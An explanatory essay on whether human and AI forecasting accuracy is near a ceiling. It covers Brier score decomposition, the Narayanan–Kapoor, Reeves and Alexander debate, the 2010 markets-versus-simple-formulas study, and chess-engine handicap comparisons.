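# Is there a ceiling on forecasting accuracy? Superforecasters, statistical models and AI

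## How forecasts are scored, and what a plateau would be

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events, such as whether a government will fall by June or inflation will pass 3% next month. As of late 2026, AI systems do this about as well as the best human forecasters. Some people think humans were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, so AI will level off at or slightly above their accuracy. Others expect AI to become much more accurate than them.

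The dispute draws on the records of several kinds of forecaster. Superforecasters are people whose probability forecasts have proven unusually accurate. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the team grouped its top performers together each year, and that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions when they might have been expected to fall back towards the average. A crowd forecast is the average or median of many people's forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price can serve as a probability. Statistical models use a formula to compute a forecast from past data. The simplest, called baseline models, just repeat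 something like the historical average. The newest forecasters are systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They often run inside a scaffold, software that makes the model search for news, split up a question, forecast several times and combine the answers.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An uninformed guess of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

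Older scores for yes-or-no questions need to be halved to match the modern scale. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) shows that the tournament in which superforecasters became known used the same kind of sum.

A little algebra shows what the score contains. Let p be the best probability anyone could give for an event on the information available at the time, and let f be the forecast. With probability p the event happens and the forecaster scores (1 − f)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the forecaster scores f². The expected score is therefore

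p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast f. It is the irreducible error, which no forecaster could have avoided with the information available. The term (f − p)² is the removable error, which is zero when f equals p.

| Best probability p | Forecast f | Irreducible error | Removable error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
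| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0475 | 0.0225 | 0.07 |

Since the removable error is zero only when the forecast f equals the true probability p, forecasters gain nothing on average by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. Brier wanted this property. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

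In the bottom row of the table, a forecaster who is 15 points off on an easy question expects a score of 0.07, a third of what a flawless forecaster expects on the 70% question. So a raw score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. Among the language models in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%.

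Average scores also reward some skills more than others. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin-flips averages about 0.125. A second forecaster has no insight into the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second looks clearly better, although perfect foresight about rare disasters might be far more useful to anyone using the forecasts.

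If we knew an event's true probability p, we could measure how far a forecaster was from the ceiling by subtracting p(1 − p) from the score. But a real event happens or fails to happen only once, and nobody observes its p. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls a forecaster who knows the true probability the "savant" and points out that this person is fictional. In the simulated worlds of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), however, the probabilities are known, so excess error, meaning error above the savant's, can be measured directly. On questions with middling probabilities, 24 language models averaged an excess error of about 0.14, which is worse than they would have done by always answering 50%.

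How much of a score is "irreducible" also depends on what people know, because p does. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example in which a signal takes one of two values, equally often, and the event has a 90% chance under one value and a 10% chance under the other. A forecaster who sees the signal can get the expected score down to 0.09. A forecaster who can't see it can do no better than forecast 50%, which scores 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is removable if someone could have found the signal, but it counts as irreducible for as long as nobody collects it.

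### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can go wrong in calibration or in discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should occur. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give different probabilities to events that turn out differently. In the signal example, the forecaster who always says 50% has perfect calibration, because half the events happen, but no discrimination.

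A standard formula, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits an average Brier score along these lines:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened. Merkle and Hartman stress that it depends on the environment, not the forecaster. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports the split for Claude Opus on resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For events after the model's training data ended, the figures were 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved the model's score by only 0.012, so any larger improvement had to come from better separating the events that would happen from those that would not.

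The 0.215 is the uncertainty term, the score of a forecaster who ignores the questions and always gives the base rate. Discrimination lowers the score from there, so the irreducible error can be lower than 0.215. In the signal example, the uncertainty is 0.25 and the irreducible error is only 0.09. The irreducible error for the Polymarket questions is unknown, which Li and colleagues list among their study's limitations.

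Calibration is easier to repair than discrimination. If events given an 80% chance happen 70% of the time, a statistician can relabel those forecasts as 70%. Zhu and Ebert note in their guide to verifying weather forecasts that relabelling can't improve discrimination, because it adds no knowledge of which days differ from which. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a forecast is useful. Paleka and colleagues describe a papal conclave with 100 cardinals, where giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. On this one small set the observer's calibration looks worse, but the observer gets the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for giving every cardinal 1%.

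### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

Nobody can observe p, but two forecasters who answer the same question at the same time have the same p(1 − p) term in their expected scores. Subtracting one score from the other cancels that term and leaves the difference between their removable errors. A steady gap over many questions is good evidence that the worse forecaster had removable error left, but it doesn't measure how much the better one still has. If AI beats superforecasters on shared questions, superforecasters were below the ceiling. If they tie, both may have reached it, or both may fall short by the same amount.

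The cancellation fails when people answer different questions. Forecasters who choose their own questions can look more or less skilled depending on which ones they pick, a problem that *An IRT forecasting model* tries to solve by estimating skill and difficulty together. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI against superforecasters, also adjusts scores for difficulty. For questions built from public datasets, it uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty from how all the forecasting methods did on it, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). These corrections depend on accurate difficulty estimates. MacKay holds that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments.

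ForecastBench now reports the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Perfect foresight scores 100%, and a constant 50% forecast scores 50%. The rescaling alone does not adjust for question difficulty. A forecaster who always gave the true probability would score about 54% on questions where that probability is 0.7 and 78% where it is 0.95.

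### Four causes of a plateau

A plateau is a levelling-off of accuracy, and a flat line on a chart can have at least four causes. The world may be unpredictable, or the needed information may be unavailable, and both keep the irreducible error high. One method may have reached its limit, leaving removable error that another method could eliminate. Or the test may be unable to register further gains, in which case the flat line may not show how much of either kind of error remains.

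**An unpredictable world.** Some outcomes may depend on chance that no amount of data would resolve. If so, markets, people and models should score about the same even when they use separate information and different methods. Combining their forecasts would improve accuracy little, and new data would not improve it until the event drew near. Agreement alone is weak evidence of this, because similar forecasters make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.75 between the errors of four Claude models on the same new events, but those models had similar origins and saw only the wording of the question. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know whether the ceiling has been reached, since an outcome that today's data can't predict might be easy to predict with tomorrow's. That seems logically right, but years of new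 data and new methods without improvement would still be a reason to doubt further gains.

If a plateau comes from **missing information**, better methods make no difference as long as everyone uses the same inputs, but a new source of data produces a jump, and a person with private data does better than everyone else. The clearest example comes from outside world events. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict American children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age 9. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction, the best model reached 0.19. To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). One girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each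 morning, which the survey had not covered. Another had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, when the two were physically fighting. A longer questionnaire could have recorded both facts, but not the death of a third girl's father, which happened after the last survey. All three cases contributed to the same low score, so the score alone can't be used to separate missing information from later events that nobody could have recorded.

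Anderson and Bjarnadottir (2024), in *As good as it gets?*, offer a rough test of whether predictions from a dataset can still be improved. They imagine a model that sees all the answers but must make similar predictions for similar cases, and they treat its remaining error as an estimate of the lowest error achievable with that data. If a real model's error is much higher, there is probably room to improve. The method is a heuristic without guarantees, and it needs comparable cases laid out as rows of data, which are rarely available for questions about a coup or a ceasefire.

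A plateau can also mean **an exhausted method**, where one approach stops improving while another, given the same information and questions, scores better. For example, averaging repeated forecasts from one model removes random scatter, but once the scatter is gone, more averaging doesn't help. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) splits the improvement from training into less bias, more relevant information and less noise. A model trained on the Brier score gained a lot from information and little from noise reduction, while models trained with other rules made similar overall gains through a different mix. Two models with the same score may therefore have very different amounts of room to improve, depending on where their past gains came from.

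A plateau can appear because the test has hit its limits. The leaders then score about the same and swap places from one round to the next, but more questions or harder ones separate them. Luck is a large part of this. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster always forecasts 50% while another is always 10 points off. MacKay calculates that the first will still lose to the second about one time in six on a test of 100 questions, and about one time in fifty on a test of 400. Better forecasters are harder to separate, because halving the error quarters the gap in scores but only halves the noise. By the same arithmetic, keeping the chance of a wrong ranking at one in fifty takes about 1,600 questions for a 5-point error and about 10,000 for a 2-point error. Even more questions are needed when outcomes are correlated, as when many depend on one election.

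Mistakes in recording how questions turned out also limit how low a forecaster's error score can go. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% when software decides the outcomes, which would give even a perfect forecaster a score between 0.01 and 0.05. The choice of what to score forecasts against can also create a limit. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose original design scored forecasts on open market questions by how closely they matched the crowd's current forecast. A system whose forecasts were more accurate than the crowd's would have lost points for the difference until the question closed.

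## The case that forecasters are already near the limit

If the best human forecasters have little error left that can be removed, AI can beat them only slightly, if at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted roughly this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

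Computers beat people at chess because they can check enormous numbers of moves very quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks reward speed so heavily. They argue that in many other tasks, chance produces most of the error and people already come close to the lowest error possible. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that forecasting involves fairly simple computation. In their view, better data and training can improve it a great deal, but a well-trained team with modest software can get almost everything out of the data that exists.

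People who think forecasters are already near the limit have in mind cases like election forecasting. The forecaster needs the polls, a record of how wrong past polls were and a sensible way to combine the two. A laptop can do the arithmetic in seconds, and a computer a million times faster would get the same answer from the same polls.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He accepted that some error is irreducible but saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. He argued that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have picked professional pundits, and someone looking in 2010 would have picked individual superforecasters. Teams with better tools have since overtaken both. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this history fits their view, because they think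 human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology. They also said that irreducible error can change over time, since better polling would lower it.

This reply makes the prediction harder to test. If a human team may use any AI, it can copy the best AI's forecasts, and no AI will ever be much more accurate than the team. The prediction can be wrong only if "simple automated tools" excludes the leading AI forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also put no number on "meaningfully", and they admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration.

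Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, tried to make the claim testable. They gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. AI could meet this standard by beating superforecasters who worked without AI, or by getting a better Brier score than a respected platform on a representative set of questions. That is an easier test than beating a team with tools. By the deadline an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still hold if AI tied with humans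 or led narrowly.

### Forecasting as next month's weather

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about forecasting by reasoning about tasks and tools, but they give no scores to show how near people are to the limit. Daniel Reeves, who has some data, argues for a similar view in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026).

Reeves thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. Weather is chaotic, so differences too small to measure grow until they decide the outcome, and a forecaster looking a month ahead can say little beyond what is normal for the season. Reeves sees a match between two top teams the same way. The result is roughly a coin flip, though accounting for home advantage improves the forecast a bit, and studying the star players' Twitter feeds might improve it very slightly. After that, he argues, even a superintelligence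 couldn't do much better than giving the favourite about a 60% chance.

Reeves therefore expects AI forecasters to become "slightly superhuman". In a footnote, he limits this claim to the next couple of years and concedes that it may not hold for an actual superintelligence. So his argument concerns near-term gains in AI accuracy and leaves the eventual ceiling open.

Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about forecasting but disagrees with them about most other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as the exception and expect people with tools to remain competitive with AI in most fields. Reeves thinks forecasting is the exception and that AI will become "wildly superhuman" at most other things, as he believes it is already becoming at maths and programming. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that depends entirely on the luck of the draw. No machine can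 be better than a child at Candy Land, but that is because of the game, not a weakness in the machine. The comparison exaggerates, because superforecasters clearly have skill, but Reeves's argument only requires that extra skill soon stops improving forecasts.

The disagreement affects what a plateau in AI forecasting would mean. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 post that Reeves was answering, treats forecasting as a test case for AI in general. Alexander wrote that if AI plateaus at the level of the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too. Reeves has the better argument. If accuracy levels off because chance decides world events, the plateau is no evidence about programming, where success depends much less on chance. A plateau would be a bad sign for AI more broadly only if forecasts still contained removable error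 and AI kept failing to remove it.

### Markets against simple formulas

The data come from a study Reeves co-wrote sixteen years earlier, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010). At the time, enthusiasts wanted governments and companies to adopt prediction markets, because markets usually beat polls and statistical models. *Prediction Without Markets* examined how large that advantage was. In a blog summary of the same name, Goel (2010) argued that people care too much about who comes first. He called this "Gold Medal Syndrome", after the 2008 Olympic 100 metres final, where 340 milliseconds separated Usain Bolt from the runner in eighth place.

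The researchers chose sports and films because results arrive often and the markets are large and mature. For American professional football they compared six methods:

- The Las Vegas betting market.
- TradeSports, an online betting exchange.
- Probability Sports, a contest with cash prizes for accurate probabilities. The researchers averaged all the entries, 1.4 million forecasts on 2,017 games between 2000 and 2007.
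- A poll on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of 15 weeks of the 2008 season, 100 people earned three cents per forecast regardless of accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers from those who said they were confident.
- A baseline model that gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, the historical average.
- A "win-loss" model that adjusted the 58% for the two teams' recent results.

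The win-loss model is a single line of arithmetic:

P(home team wins) = b + (R_A − R_B)/2

Here b is 0.58, R_A is the share of the home team's last 16 games that it won, and R_B is the same share for the visitors. The formula doesn't include injuries, tactics or the weather. If a team with 12 wins hosts a team with 6, its chance of winning is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.375)/2, or about 77%. If the weaker team hosts instead, its chance is about 39%.

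Goel and colleagues measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which for probabilities is the square root of the Brier score. Both markets scored 0.46, the contest, the poll and the win-loss model scored 0.47, and the baseline scored 0.49. The people earning three cents a forecast separated likely wins from unlikely ones about as well as Las Vegas did, at least over one season, but their calibration was much worse.

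The researchers also converted every forecast into a predicted points margin, partly to avoid putting the markets at a disadvantage, since football betting mostly uses margins. The Las Vegas data covered 7,152 games from 1978 to 2008. The baseline was typically off by 14.5 points, the win-loss model by about 13.7, the contest by 13.4 and the markets by 13.3. Despite the money and attention they attract, the markets were only about 3% more accurate than the three-parameter win-loss model and 1% more accurate than the contest's enthusiasts.

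For baseball, they used 19,633 games played between 1999 and 2006. The formula was the same, except that the home team's starting chance was 54% and the records covered 162 games. The market and the formula both had an error of 0.49, against 0.50 for the baseline. The market discriminated slightly better, at 0.09 against 0.07 for the formula. Squaring those figures gives the amount by which discrimination lowers each Brier score. By that measure, the formula seems to have achieved about 60% of the market's improvement, though the rounding makes this very approximate.

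To check whether sport was a special case, the researchers also predicted the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films released between September 2008 and September 2009. The market forecast came from prices on the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money, on the day before each film's release. The simple model used only the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before release. The baseline assumed that every film would earn the average, $8.1 million.

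Because some films earn a thousand times more than others, Goel and colleagues measured these errors on a logarithmic scale. The baseline's error was 1.90, which corresponds to being wrong about a film's earnings by a factor of about 6.7. The simple model's error was 0.69 (a factor of about 2.0) and the market's was 0.65 (about 1.9). The researchers concluded from all three cases that two or three numbers contain nearly all the predictive power, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

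### How 3% can also be half as much again

*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by Alexander, describes the same football result much more favorably. A formula that accounted for which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8, from 14.5 with no knowledge of the teams to 13.7. The market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the formula had. Alexander calls these gaps percentage points; they are points in the game, but the ratio is the same.

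Both descriptions are correct because each divides 0.4 by a different number. The 3% is 0.4 divided by the formula's total error of 13.7, most of which may be luck that no forecaster could have removed. The "half" is 0.4 divided by the progress the formula had already made.

The results in the table are recomputed as squared errors, which are easier to compare because irreducible and removable error add up once squared, as they do in the Brier score. The market column uses Las Vegas for football and the Hollywood Stock Exchange for films.

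| Events | Baseline error | Simple model error | Market error | Squared error removed by simple model | Squared error removed by market | Simple model's share of market's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all games (points) | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 11% | 16% | 68% |
| Football, lopsided games (points) | 15.1 | 13.5 | 13.2 | 20% | 24% | 85% |
| Films (log scale) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 87% | 88% | 98% |

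The 98% for films is weak evidence that the market added nothing, because the baseline was very poor. It predicted the same takings for an art-house film and a blockbuster, so any sensible model would have achieved most of the available gain. The market's squared error was 11% lower than the simple model's for films but only 6% lower for football, which reverses the ranking. Neither percentage measures how much removable error was left, which is what matters for a ceiling.

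Alexander suggests that a 6% improvement on a log scale is better than it sounds. In money terms it is small, since the typical miss falls from a factor of about 1.99 to 1.92, and with only 97 films some of that could be luck. His stronger point is that the number of screens already shows whether a film is a Disney release or a small independent one, so the market had little to add to a model that used it. Cinemas decide how many screens to give a film partly by guessing how many people will come, which means the "simple" model drew on the film trade's own forecast. People forecasting a coup or a ceasefire rarely have anything like it.

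The value of a 3% gain depends on who uses the forecast. Goel and colleagues accept that a small edge can add up to a lot of money for gamblers or high-frequency traders. They doubt it matters much in politics or business, where the events of interest are rare and a forecast is just one input to a decision that can go wrong in many other ways. They also point out that markets may react faster than polls or models. In 1995, for example, the market price of a contract on Colin Powell winning the Republican nomination collapsed within minutes after he scheduled a press conference, as traders guessed he was about to withdraw.

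### Whether sport is a fair test

Alexander's main objection is that leagues deliberately make sport unpredictable, because nobody would watch a sport that the tallest player always won. They use salary caps and player drafts to spread talent evenly, then put equal numbers of players on a symmetrical field. He guesses that even when the best team plays the worst, the odds might be only 90–10, whereas the odds on a question like whether the United States will bomb Canada next month could be 99–1 or more. A large advance in forecasting skill would therefore still look small in sport.

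Goel and colleagues knew that salary caps push games towards 50–50, so they repeated the football analysis on lopsided games, in which one team had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and the other had lost at least 9. These made up 37% of the data. The baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, as expected, but the other errors barely changed, at 13.0 for TradeSports, 13.2 for Las Vegas, 13.4 for the contest and 13.5 for the win-loss model. The win-loss model achieved 85% of the Las Vegas market's improvement over the baseline, up from 68%.

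This result helps their case, but many of the "lopsided" games were still between closely matched teams. A team with nine wins playing a team with seven would qualify, and the win-loss formula gives the stronger team only a 64% chance of winning at home. So the test doesn't cover the 99–1 questions that Alexander has in mind.

His own answer relies on a comparison with geopolitics. The football markets beat the 0.25 Brier score of a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04. The Metaculus Pros, forecasters whom the platform pays because of their track records, beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. That margin is about three times as large, so the football figure is not a universal limit on what skill can achieve.

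Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with skill. If 30% of the events on a list of questions happen, someone who knows only that and answers 30% every time scores 0.21, which is 0.04 better than answering 50% every time. Even so, the gap is large enough that Alexander is very likely right that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football games.

It doesn't follow that geopolitical forecasters have more room to improve. The Pros' total error is about 0.12 (0.13 better than 0.25), compared with about 0.21 for the football markets, but they could be right at the limit or a long way from it. Alexander still thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans, but he grants that a looser version of Reeves's lesson might apply here. Markets may predict whether the US will bomb Iran somewhat better than other methods do, but that improvement could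 be small compared with the benefit of knowing that the country is Iran and not Canada.

He also used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to check whether markets' lead has grown since 2010 by repeating the study with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets. The output showed almost exactly the same results as the original, even though trading volume has grown enormously. This would support Reeves's argument, but Alexander couldn't follow the AI's reasoning and doesn't vouch for it, so the result is weak evidence until someone repeats the analysis properly.

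### How close the markets were to the limit

The win-loss model certainly had some removable error, because the market's error was smaller. How much removable error the market still had is unknown, and the football numbers are consistent with very different answers. If a perfect forecaster with all the information available before kick-off would still be off by 13.2 points, the market had eliminated about 80% of the model's removable squared error, and nobody could do much better than the market. If the perfect forecaster would be off by 12 points, the market had eliminated only about 25%, and a better forecaster could eliminate up to about 75% more.

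Two of the findings suggest that forecasters have little room left to improve. Las Vegas gamblers, exchange traders and contest entrants turned opinions into numbers in different ways, yet their errors differed by only about 0.1 points. Goel and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the Las Vegas forecasts by building a model that started from the market's predicted margin and could correct for any bias about particular teams or favourites. On games not used to fit it, the model was off by 13.3 points, the same as the market alone.

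The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Gamblers and enthusiasts follow the same news and can easily share blind spots. The check for bias would have caught a tendency to overrate one team, but not a failure to use details about injuries or tactics that nobody had thought to collect. Bookmakers also take a cut of each bet, so small errors in the odds can persist because nobody would profit from correcting them. Football markets may well be near their limit, and the study is decent evidence that the gains in accuracy from extra effort shrink quickly in a sport with plentiful public data.

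Elections are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and there the markets were clearly less accurate than they could have been. Goel and colleagues describe earlier work by the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, who noticed that polls taken long before a vote make the current leader look safer than they are. After correcting for this, Erikson and Wlezien got better forecasts from the polls than the Iowa Electronic Markets, a well-known election market, had produced. The correction was a simple statistical adjustment, the kind of tool that Narayanan and Kapoor expect a trained team to use. But the market had run for years with real money at stake, and its prices still contained error that someone could remove with public polls.

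## The case that there is much room above human forecasters

Removable error in one election market doesn't show how much remains in forecasts generally, which Alexander tried to estimate on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He put about a 70% chance on AI far surpassing top human forecasters, and expected to learn within a year or two whether he was right. He argued that some improvement must be possible because even the best human forecaster has bad days, but that perfection is out of reach because some questions could depend on quantum effects that are random even in principle. The limit must therefore lie between today's best scores and a perfect one, and he preferred to debate where in that range it falls.

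To get candidate numbers, he supposed that AI's eventual lead over the best humans will be as large as one of three earlier leads: betting markets' lead over simple formulas, an elite team's lead over ordinary professionals, or chess engines' lead over grandmasters. He admits that this method can't settle the question convincingly, and he didn't derive his 70% from it.

### The scale

Alexander measures everything on a scale from FutureEval, Metaculus' programme for comparing AI forecasters with people. The scale builds on the peer scores described in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. On a yes-or-no question, the gap between two forecasters is the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, multiplied by 100. Someone who gave 80% to an event that occurred finishes 69 points ahead of someone who gave it 40%.

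These are Alexander's approximate positions, some of which he guessed:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best language model without a scaffold | 20 |
| Metaculus crowd | 25 |
| Best AI with a scaffold | 30 |
| Metaculus Pros | 35 |
| Prediction markets | 25 to 50, with a question mark |
| World's best team, in ideal conditions | 40 to 50 |
| Perfect foresight | about 100 |

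Alexander writes that GPT-4 defines the zero point. Metaculus says it is GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and calls the choice arbitrary. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses, also gives GPT-4o. The error doesn't affect the gaps between scores, because moving the zero point shifts every score equally. Alexander's human figures also look about right. On the leaderboard in Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, two entries score higher than all the models, at 36.00 and 22.38, which is consistent with his figures for the Pros and the crowd.

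The top of the scale is less certain, because the score for perfect foresight depends on the mix of questions. Going from 50% to certainty on a yes-or-no question earns 69 points, though Alexander puts 120 points between a forecaster who always says 50% and perfect foresight. On a question with eight possible answers, going from equal probabilities to certainty earns 208. Alexander says his round figure of 100 comes partly from coincidence and generous rounding.

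He also warns that the scale is nonlinear, so moving from −20 to 0 represents more real progress than moving from 0 to 20. He carried on "nervously" because most of the distortion lies below zero. He also needs to convert Brier scores into points on this scale, and there is no fixed conversion rate. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.98 and 0.998, but they are 230 peer points apart.

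### Markets over simple formulas

Alexander's lowest limit, 56, comes from the football and film study by Goel and colleagues. He converted the market's advantage over the simple formula into a Brier score and then into Metaculus points. He doesn't show the steps, but a rough reconstruction gives nearly the same number. In football, the market's Brier score was about 0.01 better than the formula's. The Pros' 35 points correspond to a Brier score of about 0.12, and perfect foresight would earn 100 points with a Brier score of 0. If points rise evenly as the Brier score falls from 0.12 to 0, an improvement of 0.01 is worth 5 or 6 points. Adding that to 50, the top of the range for the best human team, gives 55 or 56.

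The same football result can produce very different limits, depending on how it is applied to the Pros. The market cut the formula's squared error by about 6%, and cutting the Pros' error by 6% would raise their score only from 35 to about 39. But the market's gain was also about half as large as the gain the formula had already made. If AI could extend the Pros' lead over a constant 50% forecast by half, it would score about 70. The football data give no reason to prefer one of these conversions over the others.

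Even taken at face value, a score of 56 only weakly supports Alexander's side. If the best human team already scores 50, a system that scores 56 would be slightly superhuman, which is what Reeves predicts.

### Samotsvety over other professionals

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with unusually strong records, is at the top of Alexander's scale. If Samotsvety scores 50, the Pros score 35, and AI beats Samotsvety by the same 15-point margin, the limit is 65.

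Samotsvety's *Team achievements* reports that a three-person team came first in 2020 and 2021 on INFER, a forecasting platform formerly called CSET-Foretell. The team's relative score for 2021 was −3.259, where lower is better, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group called "Pro Forecasters". On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the Samotsvety members who report their scores had Brier scores between 63% and 82% of the median for the same questions.

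Those results are impressive, but they don't show a 15-point lead. Average Brier scores can't differ by more than 2, even on the older, doubled scale, so the INFER figures must be totals over many questions. A good team can get a larger total by answering more questions. The Good Judgment Open ratios compare members with the median participant on a public site, who probably isn't a superforecaster.

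The members also wrote the page themselves and chose which contests to mention. The page includes a fourth place on a small prediction market, which came from a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine. Luck is unlikely to explain two first places in a row, but picking out the top scorers after the results are in exaggerates their lead.

Alexander concedes much of this. He calls Samotsvety's track-record page "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer told him that a score of 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. At 40, Samotsvety leads the Pros by 5 points instead of 15, which lowers the limit from 65 to 45. The limit from the market comparison also falls, from 56 to about 46.

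### Chess engines over grandmasters

Alexander uses chess to estimate a limit on forecasting accuracy of around 85. When a computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to put the human back in front. Alexander reports that engines can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds to three because progress hasn't clearly stopped. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then treats Samotsvety as the champion and the Pros as the average grandmasters, and multiplies the gap between them by three to reach his limit.

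The sum isn't quite right. The 15-point gap assumes Samotsvety scores 50, and adding three times that gap to 50 gives 95. You get 85 only by adding it to 40 instead. If Samotsvety scores 40, the gap is 5 and the limit is 55.

The figure of three pawns is fairly accurate, at least for slow games. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine with special versions for handicap play. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run them, values a missing knight at about 3 pawns, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the engine started without a rook and the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, against players who were mostly well below grandmaster level. Kaufman estimates that a knight is a fair handicap against a strong grandmaster in slow games.

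The engine can give up much more in fast games. Leela Chess Zero offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games (*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026). The engine played without its queen and the human without a knight, a handicap of about 5 pawns by Kaufman's values. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, scored above half, with 20 points to 14. The handicap the engine can overcome therefore depends heavily on how long the human has to think, which makes it a poor measure of the distance to perfect play.

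A deeper problem with using handicaps this way is that a player who starts a queen down would lose to a perfect opponent however well they played. The engine wins by keeping the position so complicated that the human eventually makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody given a rook's advantage beat it without playing at least 97% accurately, as measured by another engine. Its developers tune it for these games, so a growing handicap may reflect greater skill at exploiting human mistakes rather than play that is closer to perfect. Forecasters predicting world events don't face an opponent trying to induce mistakes in this way.

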